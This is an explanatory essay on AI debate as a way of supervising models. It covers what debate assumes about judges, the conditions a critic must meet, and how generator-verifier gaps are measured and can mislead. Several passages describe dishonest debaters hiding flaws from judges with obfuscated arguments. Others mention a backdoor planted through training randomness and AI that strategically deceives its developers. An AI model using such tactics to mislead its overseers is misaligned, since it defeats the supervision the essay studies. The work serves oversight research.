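# Generator-verifier gaps in language models as evidence for AI debate

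## What does debate assume about judging, and what would a measured gap show?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI on questions the supervisor could not settle alone. Two models argue for or against an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, gives the verdict. Developers would use the verdicts as rewards in training, so the models would learn to produce whatever wins debates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that truthful answers would win.

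Debate was proposed to address a weakness in the usual practice of training language models on human ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a rater who cannot tell true answers from false ones will reward answers that sound true, which teaches the model only to sound truthful. Debate helps the rater by adding a second model, which is rewarded for exposing whatever the first one got wrong or concealed.

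That help is worth having only if flaws are easier to expose and check than to hide. The generator-verifier gap is the amount by which a model verifies answers better than it generates them, on a stated measure. It seems to show whether this condition holds, and researchers can obtain it without running any debates. How informative it is about debate depends on what debate requires.

### The game and its central claim

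In the simplest version of debate, both models see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each model to raise its own chance of winning. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

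Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a traveller who asks two models where to go on vacation. Alice answers first and says Alaska, then Bob says Bali. The traveller acts as judge and can compare two destinations, but could never survey all of them. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one model resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the traveller's mind. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii, since that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument, and the traveller judges the point where it ends without ever seeing a full list of considerations such as beaches, temperatures and the time of year.

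Debate rests on a central claim from Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Debate also requires debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Having one model play both sides meets this requirement.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) counts a debater as lying only if it defends a false statement that it believes to be false. This distinction matters for experiments because when a model makes an honest mistake, an identical opponent may well share the mistaken belief and see nothing to refute. When a model lies, an identical opponent probably knows the truth, but the liar has chosen its answer and argument to hide the flaw.

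Several recent experiments use a variant of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a critic looks for flaws in it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take eight votes from the judge on each answer. If six favour the answer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each vote against the answer raises the critic's reward. The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may instead agree with the answer. A natural baseline for both kinds of debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no critic replies.

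### Generation, verification and critique

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares three tasks, which the traveller's question can illustrate. Generation is producing an answer, here naming Bali out of all the places in the world. Verification, which Saunders and colleagues call discrimination, is judging an answer that has already been given, here whether Bali is a good choice for this traveller. The judgement need only be a yes, a no or a score. Critique is saying in words what is wrong with the answer, here that the passport will not arrive in time.

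Saunders and colleagues also define the task of deciding whether a critique is valid, which is the judge's task in a debate. For example, a traveller who is told that a plan leaves too little time to get a passport has to find out how long passports take. The critic verifies the answer, while the judge verifies an objection to it. A model may be good at verifying answers to questions on which its judge is very bad at verifying objections.

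### Four conditions

Refuting a lie takes several steps, and each can fail separately.

The first is detection, which means that a critic as able as the answerer can tell that an answer is flawed. Alice has to notice that something is wrong with Bali, but she doesn't need to know what. She might only recognise it as the sort of trip that travellers like this one end up cancelling.

Such a hunch gives the traveller nothing to check, so debate also needs articulation, meaning that the critic can say where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a very large number that quick tests prove is not prime but whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime by arguing that no smaller prime divides it, first for primes below some number X and then for the rest. The honest debater knows that at least one step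 is false but cannot say which, since a reliable way to tell would also be a way to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think that this particular trick would defeat debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, and their case for debate assumes, among other things, that there are no such arguments.

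A critic can sometimes find a flaw by searching, without knowing in advance where it is. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine a claim that holds if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice asserts that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob, the critic, picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, the probability that it is misreported is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, so a few attempts will probably catch her. If Alice instead asserted that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol that Li and colleagues propose lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Articulation is therefore less demanding for arguments that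 tolerate a few errors than for long chains in which every step must be correct.

The checking condition requires that, once the critic has named a flaw, the judge can assess the objection more easily than the original question. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a key assumption of using models to assist evaluators, and give the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) likewise attributes the appeal of debate to the judge's ability to decide between competing solutions without having to solve the problem. In the vacation example, the judge can check the objection with one call to the passport office instead of surveying possible destinations around the world. Other objections are harder to check. Saunders and colleagues mention a plan for solving climate change, where checking the plan may raise complex economic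 questions, and checking those may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

Checking can also fail when the objection is simple and correct. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Michael and colleagues include this condition in the central claim, which they word as saying that a debater cannot get away with what its opponent can convincingly refute "in the eyes of the judge".

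The last condition, asymmetry, is that sound answers do not attract equally convincing false objections. The vacation debate may already violate it. If expedited service would deliver the passport in time, Alice's objection was false, and a traveller who stopped reading there would have rejected Bali, a good answer. In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest debater can respond to the honest side's proof by repeating the honest debater's complaint word for word, insisting that some step is wrong but that it is impossible to tell which. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers questions such as the solution of a system of equations and the choice between two immigration policies. On questions like the second, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

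Theorists have a compact way of writing these demands down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a verifier that accepts or rejects a claim after hearing both sides, and they require two properties, with c above one half and s below it:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, its honest defender gets it accepted with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does.
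- Soundness: if the claim is false, the honest opponent keeps the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever the defender does.

The honest side must be able to do this with limited computation, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computation. In these terms, asymmetry is part of completeness. Soundness requires detection, articulation and checking, so a protocol can fail it even when the critic knows the claim is false.

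### What the usual gap reaches

To measure a generator-verifier gap, a researcher has a model answer a set of questions, has the same model judge the answers, and scores both against ground truth, an independent standard of correctness. The verifier only has to give a verdict or a number. It doesn't have to explain its verdict or persuade a weaker judge, and no opponent tries to talk a judge out of a correct verdict. The measurement is therefore direct evidence only of how well the model detects errors. If a model can pick out its own bad answers, it can probably also pick out those of an identical opponent when it acts as a critic.

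Even there, a measured gap only loosely matches what debate assumes. The gap is the difference between a model's ability to verify answers and its ability to generate them, while a critic needs to reach a certain level of verification ability. A model that answers poorly but catches half of its errors can show a clear gap and still miss the other half, and a model that answers well makes so few errors that its gap can only be small. Gap measurements also usually use answers from a model that is trying to be right, whereas debate training rewards a model for getting answers past its critic. A verifier that copes with ordinary mistakes may miss flaws that training has selected for being hard to see.

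A verdict doesn't show whether the other conditions hold. A model that correctly marks Bali as a bad choice may be unable to mention the passport, or may mention it to a traveller who can't check. It may also be able to make an equally persuasive complaint about every other destination.

Elasky and colleagues distinguish the generator-verifier gap from the critic-judge gap, which is how much better the critic classifies answers as right or wrong than the judge does alone. A critic might verify far better than it generates and still be no better at verifying than the judge, in which case its objections have little to add. The critic-judge gap is closer to what debate needs, but neither gap measures whether the judge will make use of the critic's better verification.

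### Experiments that would bear on the rest

Measuring articulation requires comparing a model's verdicts with its critiques of the same answers. Saunders and colleagues train a single model on all the tasks, so that the critic should know about any mistake the answerer knows about. They sample two answers to a question and record which one the verifier prefers. The model then criticises each answer, a person rates how valid and severe each criticism is, and the answer with the less damaging criticism is selected. If the verifier picks better answers than the critiques do, the difference is called the discriminator-critique gap, and it means the model detects flaws that it does not put into words. Saunders and colleagues also had people plant flaws by writing misleading answers, which allows a more specific test because the researcher knows in advance what a good critique should mention.

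The most direct test of checking would have the same judges rule on answers unaided and on whether particular objections are valid, then score both against ground truth. Researchers more often vary the help that a judge receives. Michael and colleagues ask judges about a story they have not read. In debate, two people who have read it argue for rival answers and reveal short quotations. In consultancy, one expert argues for a single answer, which is correct half the time. Because the judges lack the text, success might mean only that the quotations supplied the missing evidence. Elasky and colleagues show the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a critic can mainly contribute reasoning. Their consultant also defends an answer it produced itself. A consultant told to defend an answer it would reject is a weak baseline, which alone can make debate look good.

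A judge may also have known the answer before the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, record each judge's choice and confidence before and after the debate or consultancy. They arrange for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. They can then count the judges who correct a false belief after a debate separately from those who abandon a true one. The second count is relevant to asymmetry as well as to checking.

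A proper test of asymmetry needs correct answers and a critic with a reason to attack them. Kenton and colleagues' training set-up has both, because the critic earns a reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. They use mathematics problems with known solutions but don't use those solutions to reward the debaters, so they can track whether the judge still tells right answers from wrong ones as the critic learns to win.

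Liu and colleagues study rhetoric in debates about detective stories with known culprits. One model accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a bias in the judge, such as by adding jargon, padding or a logical fallacy, and leave the other side's turns unchanged. They apply each device to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. If a device moves judges as far towards the innocent suspect as towards the culprit, it can persuade them to accept a false objection as well as a true one.

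## Why might judging be easier than producing, and where does the argument fail?

The detection and checking conditions both draw on the intuition that good work is easier to recognise than to produce. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, stated this as a principle, "evaluation is easier than generation". Leike, then at OpenAI, hoped that AI systems would soon do much of the research needed to make AI safe, while people evaluated it. The principle matters most for recursive reward modelling, in which models help people evaluate the work of other models. If evaluation is easier, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over a generator about as clever as the assistant. Leike adds that debate depends on the principle "to some extent".

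### The case from everyday life

Leike finds that judging is easier than producing in many unrelated fields. Football spectators can tell who is winning, although few of them could play at that level. Buyers can compare two smartphones, including how nice they are to hold, without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. Leike reasons that if those assessments carried no information, promotions and firings would be more or less random, and firms that skipped assessments would outcompete the rest.

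The one example with numbers is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes 1,000 hours or more, and that reviewing it takes about 12 hours across four reviewers. When the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepted a random quarter of submissions, roughly the conference's usual rate, they would agree on 62.5% of them (a 1/16 chance that both accept plus a 9/16 chance that both reject). The real committees may also agree partly because they both favor polished papers. Still, 12 hours of reviewing evidently recovers some information about 1,000 hours of work, at least about whether it is the kind of paper that gets into NeurIPS, and Leike doesn't take the example further.

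He also lists cases where judging is harder than producing. Signing your own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted dog picture. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to detect contamination, so the market is full of poor products.

The exception most relevant to debate is work designed to deceive. Spectators and smartphone buyers rarely face a deceptive opponent, but the judge in a debate may. Leike mentions that someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss an important flaw in the training code. A reviewer who suspects that code is malicious also can't safely run it to see what happens, and Leike concedes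 that rewriting it from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike restated the principle as holding "for a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. The principle does not appear in *Alignment is not solved*, which Leike published in January 2026 after moving to Anthropic. He is optimistic there mainly because measurements show that recent models behave better. The plan still needs people to evaluate AI research, and Leike expects them to manage because "we'll be able to read and understand" what an AI researcher of human ability is doing. He also suggests letting models try many ideas and then filtering the findings, which saves effort only if filtering takes less work than doing the research.

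So Leike still relies on the principle, but for work that people already understand. He calls aligning models well beyond human ability an unsolved problem. He also reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", which he says include automated alignment research.

### Problems with quick checks

Leike's most precise example comes from the theory of computation. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" given suitable evidence, such as a solution.

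Anyone can check whether a given setting of 100 true-or-false variables satisfies a list of logical conditions by going through the list, but someone looking for a setting that works has 2^100 to try. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, where confirming the answer takes a split second but finding it is practically impossible. Every problem that can be solved quickly (the class P) is also one whose solutions can be checked quickly (the class NP), since the checker can solve the problem and ignore any evidence supplied. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are quick to check but slow to solve.

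The conjecture that P and NP differ gives less support than it seems to the principle that checking is easier than solving. John Wentworth points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is by definition the class of problems with quick checks, so if P and NP differ, that supports the principle only among problems that are easy to check.

A "yes" answer to an NP problem can also be easier to check than a "no" answer. One setting that works proves that the conditions can be met, but there may be no short proof that they can't. Similarly, a single working attack proves that a program has a security hole, but proving that it has none means ruling out every possible attack. Debate is meant to exploit this difference by having a critic produce the attack, so the judge only has to confirm that it works.

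### A program that always stops

Wentworth also gives a problem where producing is easier than verifying. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, such as one that prints a word and stops. But verifying that a program halts is impossible in general, because no procedure gives the right answer for every program.

Commenters objected that the comparison is lopsided. In an NP problem, someone else sets the equations and the solver has to find a solution. In the halting example, the generator can choose any program, while the verifier has to handle every possible program. A helpful generator could supply a program with no loops or recursion, which plainly halts.

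One commenter compared the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Verifying a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back. Another commenter suggested requiring the generator to include a proof and rejecting any program whose proof was too hard to check.

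This policy works only if the customer notices the difficulty. A program may look certain to halt but contain a trick that keeps it running. The commenter with the sand pile replied that somebody else could then point out the trick. The commenter added that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, which is debate's central claim applied to software.

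Other participants were not satisfied. One observed that confirming and repairing reported holes one by one never establishes that none is left. Another doubted that the lack of known cases where a correct report is hard to confirm is very reassuring, because people would mostly fail to recognise such a case.

### What the buyer doesn't think to check

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth predicts that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his home, such as his keyboard or desk chair, he would find a flaw that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that don't affect sales. Buyers don't know what to look for, and Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI to have the same problem.

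In one of his examples in the comments, a product works only if all 100 workers on it do their parts correctly. Even after it fails at launch, a worker who made one small component cannot tell whether that component caused the failure. In another, a client outsources part of an app and gets back a large chunk of code. Tools exist for proving that code meets a specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code.

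Wentworth concludes from such cases that people can easily buy whatever they can easily check, so the properties that are hard to check become the bottleneck. On this view, if safety depends on even one property that nobody can check, such as whether an AI is strategically deceiving its developers, the plan of delegating alignment work is blocked. Wei is much more optimistic about AI in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, but expects a similar imbalance, with AI far smarter at tasks whose results are easy to verify.

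Wentworth presents this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. He thinks Christiano believes that verifying solutions is generally easy, so that delegation is viable almost everywhere, and he thinks this belief is almost certainly wrong. Christiano did not reply, but several commenters disputed this account of his views. One said that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy, and that he considers it hard, for example, to verify when hiring whether someone is good at a job.

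Another commenter, who said they shared Christiano's view, thought that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. The claim that verification is easier than generation is a comparison, so it can be true even when verification is hard. A refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if the buyer could build a better one more easily than notice the faults. People can also tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one.

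Another reply disputed Wentworth's remark that choosing the best refrigerator is a problem outside NP. Nobody has stated that choice as a formal problem, so the theory of computation barely applies to it. The same objection weakens Leike's case, since nobody has stated "do good alignment research" as a formal problem either.

The commenters are right that hidden faults don't refute the claim that judging is easier than producing. But that claim alone is too weak to support debate. Someone who can't build a refrigerator is better off with a flawed one than with none. A judge who must not approve a dangerous plan, however, can still do so by mistake, even if judging a plan is easier than writing a safe one.

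A proponent of debate could reply to Wentworth that the critic tells the judge what to pay attention to. That may be enough for the desk chair, because a buyer who is told that the armrests are too high can sit down and check. It helps less with Leike's supplements, because a buyer who is told that a pill is contaminated still has no laboratory to test it in.

### Arguments too large to search

A critic has to find a flaw before pointing it out, and Barnes and Christiano ran into trouble at this step when they had people debate physics questions. They wanted judges who reasoned well but knew little physics, so they chose people who got all five questions right on a reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong. In their format, debaters break an answer into smaller claims and object to each other's claims. They then pick one disputed claim and break it down the same way, until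 they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle. As in the vacation debate, the judge follows only one path through a possibly enormous argument, so the critic has to know which path leads to the error.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can find. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. In their illustration from formal logic, Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but Bob can't say which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then supports each assertion with two more, using new statements that are also as likely to be true as false, so that exactly one of the four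 is false. The tenth round has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, so Bob has to admit that any particular one is almost certainly correct.

Bob's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic can make the same complaint about a sound argument, as in the RSA-2048 debate. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano show one that has about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, and Barnes and Christiano considered that unreasonable to expect.

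These results also show the drawback of rejecting whatever one can't check. Doing so is harmless for programs that halt, because a simpler program is always available. But a correct answer to a physics question may have no simple justification, so a judge who distrusts every long argument will reject it along with the false answers. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions are like this.

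Leike accepts this drawback, because he expects alignment research to survive even a large loss of efficiency. He thinks people could supervise claims about primes, since they can learn how the quick tests work and treat a result as sufficient evidence. When a model gives a reliable answer without evidence, an assistant can point out what is missing, and the developers have to discard the work even if the answer is right. This keeps bad work out, but it gives up on questions that a model can answer correctly without being able to show why, and debate was meant to help with those.

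The original debate proposal proved that in an ideal debate, a judge limited to quick computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much else. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are also limited to quick computation, the judge can trust only claims in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the claims with a proof short enough to write out in full, which the judge can check quickly with some help from random sampling. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that reasoning that is short in a form an AI can judge may become infeasibly long in a form a person can judge.

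The physics debates show that people can use this strategy, but they don't show how often trained models would. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the planted errors. They were also less sure that the strategy helps in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can already manage by being ambiguous and changing the subject.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

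Leike's examples range from formal logic problems to the feel of a smartphone, and there may be no single reason why judging is easier in all of them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. It compares them by what the model verifies, how cleanly researchers can measure the outcome and how directly they can trace the ability to particular training data.

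A model with a generator-verifier gap on facts may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital. People can also recognise names on a list that they could not recall. This may be partly because answering yes or no leaves less room for error than composing an answer. Researchers can score both abilities objectively and trace them to specific training data. In Davidson and colleagues' training experiments, models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it.

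The computational gap is the one that P and NP describe. Researchers can score it just as cleanly, but the underlying skill seems to draw on many scattered training examples. With an aesthetic gap, a reader can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write like him or explain why it is brilliant. Models have similarly preferred stronger models' outputs to their own without being able to match them. No objective measure can confirm that such preferences are correct.

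A gap of one kind is poor evidence for a gap of another, because the causes differ. A factual gap can appear because a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but too seldom to recall it, which is no evidence that the model can find the faulty step in a proof. The kinds also differ in what the judge of a debate could check. A critic that finds a faulty step can show it to the judge, who can then check it. If the critic only recognises that a date is wrong, the judge has to take its word unless it has a source to quote. If the critic senses quality the way a reader senses that Shakespeare is good, it may have no reason to offer at all, and the judge would have no ground truth to test its verdict against.

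## How is the gap measured, and what can each number hide?

Researchers calculate the generator-verifier gap in several ways, and the same verdicts can show a gap on one measure and none on another. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model calculates the pay five times and gets the correct answer, $10, three times. A verifier accepts two of the three correct answers and one of the two wrong ones, so three of its five verdicts are right.

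### Verification accuracy minus solve rate

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that are right minus the solve rate, the share of answers that are right. In the babysitting example both are 60%, so the gap is zero. Elasky and colleagues calculate their generator-verifier gap this way, and so do Davidson and colleagues when a model judges its own answers.

A verifier can score well on this measure without looking at the answers. If a model solves 10% of problems, a verifier that rejects every answer is right 90% of the time. This gives an apparent gap of 80 points, although the verifier can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Even a verifier that tosses a coin would show a gap of 40 points.

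Some real verifiers come close to rejecting everything. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models write programs that check the work of AI agents. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's programs rejected every attack but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. All 19 models tested were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones.

Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of always guessing the commoner class. If a is the share of wrong answers among those the verifier sees, the corrected score is

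verification accuracy − max(a, 1 − a).

The verifier that rejects everything now scores 90% − 90%, or zero. If half of the answers are wrong, a verifier has to beat 50% to score above zero. Davidson and colleagues use this correction for answers that a user might put to the model, where the researcher decides how many are wrong.

The correction makes no difference when a model judges its own answers and solves more than half of the problems. A judge that always accepts is then right exactly as often as the model solves the problem, and plain subtraction already removes that solve rate. Elasky and colleagues' debaters solved 60–74% of problems alone and gave the right verdict 76–91% of the time, so guessing the more common class can't explain their gaps.

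### The gain from filtering

Song and colleagues instead discard the answers that the verifier rejects and measure how much more accurate the remaining answers are than the full set. In the babysitting example, two of the three accepted answers are correct, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%. This gives a gap of 6.7 points, while plain subtraction gives zero.

Their definition also covers answers that are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Write J(G) for the average quality of the answers from a generator G, and G|V for the same answers after a verifier V has filtered or reweighted them. The absolute gap is

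gap(G, V) = J(G|V) − J(G).

The relative gap divides this gain by the largest gain that was possible. Song and colleagues do the division separately for each question x and then average over the questions:

relative gap(G, V) = average over x of [Jₓ(G|V) − Jₓ(G)] / [Uₘₐₓ − Jₓ(G)].

Here Jₓ is the average quality of the answers to question x, and Uₘₐₓ is the best possible quality, which is 1 if answers are either right or wrong. In the babysitting example, the largest possible gain was 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%. Song and colleagues introduced this version because a model that is 99% accurate can gain only one point, and its remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

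Dividing each question's change in accuracy by its original error rate before averaging can change the sign of the result. Suppose filtering raises accuracy on one question from 10% to 20% and lowers it on another from 90% to 85%. The average absolute gap is +2.5 points, but the relative gaps are +11% and −50%, which average about −19%. In Song and colleagues' results on small sudoku puzzles, one model similarly has an absolute gap of +0.04 points and a relative gap of −0.61%.

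Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use nearly the same measure as the absolute gap. Their "verifier gain" is the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the solve rate. To test it, they had models answer each problem until a verifier accepted an answer, with a limit of ten attempts. Across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

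Researchers also need a rule for cases where the verifier accepts no answer. Lu and colleagues keep the last attempt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use the unfiltered solve rate. Under either rule, a verifier that rejects everything shows a gain of zero. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts these cases as failures, so the same verifier would show a loss equal to the whole solve rate.

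### The same verifier at three solve rates

The accuracy after filtering depends on three numbers:

- p is the solve rate.
- t is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.
- f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Out of all the answers, a share pt are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The accuracy after filtering is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

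Iyengar shows that the same ratio is a ceiling on a system's chance of success. If the system draws N answers and submits a random one from those the verifier accepts, its chance of success is this ratio multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. Drawing more answers brings the system closer to the ceiling but never past it.

The table below shows an illustrative calculation, not a result from any study. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones checks answers from three models that differ only in how often they are right.

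| | Solve rate 10% | Solve rate 60% | Solve rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Verification accuracy minus solve rate | +70 points | +20 points | −15 points |
| Verification accuracy minus always guessing the commoner class | −10 points | +20 points | −15 points |
| Accuracy after filtering | 31% | 86% | 99% |
| Absolute gap | 21 points | 26 points | 4 points |
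| Relative gap | 23% | 64% | 74% |

The verifier is equally good in every column, but as the solve rate rises, plain subtraction makes it look worse and the relative gap makes it look better. The absolute gap rises to a peak of 33 points at a solve rate of one third, then falls.

The relative gap equals 1 − f/s, where s is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. A stronger model gives more correct answers, so the verifier accepts a larger share. In the table, s rises from 26% to 77% while f stays at 20%, so the relative gap rises. A relative gap that grows as models improve is therefore not enough to show that they have become better at checking.

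The correction for guessing is strict enough that a verifier can get a negative corrected score even when its verdicts are useful. At a solve rate of 10%, the verifier scores 10 points below one that rejects everything, but keeping only the answers it accepts triples the accuracy.

The filtering measures don't measure how many correct answers the verifier rejects. Accuracy after filtering depends only on p and the ratio of t to f, so a verifier that accepts 8% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones gets the same absolute and relative gaps as the one in the table. That may be acceptable if more answers can easily be drawn. In a debate, a critic that objected to 92% of correct answers would be a serious problem, because the asymmetry condition requires that sound answers survive.

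Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, so the researcher must choose a threshold for accepting answers. Song and colleagues report results at the thresholds that worked best. The choice can change the gap's sign. One 14-billion-parameter model had a gap of −5.6 points on school mathematics when they kept only its top-scoring answers to each question, and +2.4 points when they kept every answer that scored above a fixed level. Results at a threshold chosen using known answers may overstate how well the verifier would do on questions where nobody has the answers.

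The formula can also mislead when applied to a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model always solves the easy half of the questions and never solves the hard half, and the verifier accepts 80% of answers to the easy questions and 20% of answers to the hard ones. Pooling all the answers gives t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and an apparent gain from 50% to 80%. This gain reflects only the verifier's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. The answers to any one question are either all right or all wrong, so filtering them can't improve accuracy on that question.

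Real data have some of this structure. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on 128 competition mathematics problems but almost never solves 44 of them. On software repair tasks, a verifier ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 79% of the time when Iyengar pooled the tasks, and 75% of the time when both answers were for the same task.

### Best-of-N win rate

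Saunders and colleagues avoid the pooling problem by comparing answers to the same question. The model writes N answers, the verifier picks the one it rates highest, and people compare the pick with an ordinary answer from the same model. An ordinary answer has a win rate of 50% by definition, and the pick can win at most 1 − 1/(2N) of the time. This ceiling makes sense if the ordinary answer is chosen at random from the same N, because it then has a 1/N chance of being the pick itself, which counts as half a win.

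Saunders and colleagues mostly use two answers, so the ceiling is 75%. They prefer this measure to accuracy partly because their models differ in how often they give flawed answers, and a verifier's accuracy would depend on how well it was calibrated to each model.

The solve rate still affects the result when answers are simply right or wrong. The verifier's choice between two answers matters only if one is right and the other wrong, which happens 2p(1 − p) of the time. If the verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts and breaks ties at random, the accuracy of its picks is

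p + p(1 − p)(t − f).

For the verifier in the table, this gives win rates of about 53%, 57% and 51% at the three solve rates. A perfect verifier would reach only 55%, 62% and 52%, because most pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones. In each case the verifier achieves 60% of the possible gain, a share equal to t − f, so the 51% win rate on the strongest model doesn't mean that it barely works there. Comparing a best-of-two result with that of a perfect verifier therefore removes the effect of the solve rate. Saunders and colleagues show a perfect verifier's results for the tasks where a program can check the answers.

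In best-of-N, the verifier always picks an answer, even when every answer is bad, so the result doesn't show whether it would have noticed that they were. This matters in debates where the judge has to accept or reject a single answer.

Some researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for almost the opposite quantity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among K samples, minus the share for which the verifier selects a correct one, so a large gap means that the verifier is poor. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces at least one correct answer to 98% of the mathematics problems when given enough samples, but its most common answer is correct on only about 43%. The gap by this definition is 55 points, whereas choosing the most common answer gains about 16 points over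 a single attempt.

### Balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Balanced accuracy averages the verifier's success on correct answers and its success on wrong ones:

balanced accuracy = (t + (1 − f)) / 2.

The verifier in the table has a balanced accuracy of 80% at every solve rate, and a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this metric for choosing between AI judges because it doesn't change with the share of correct answers in the test set.

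Macro-F1 also guards against a verifier that always gives one verdict, but less completely. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and let E be the number of mistaken verdicts of both kinds. Then

macro-F1 = TP / (2TP + E) + TN / (2TN + E).

The verifier in the table scores 66%, 79% and 58% at the three solve rates, although its error rates stay the same. When one class is rare, a few mistakes on the common class can outnumber the correct verdicts on the rare one.

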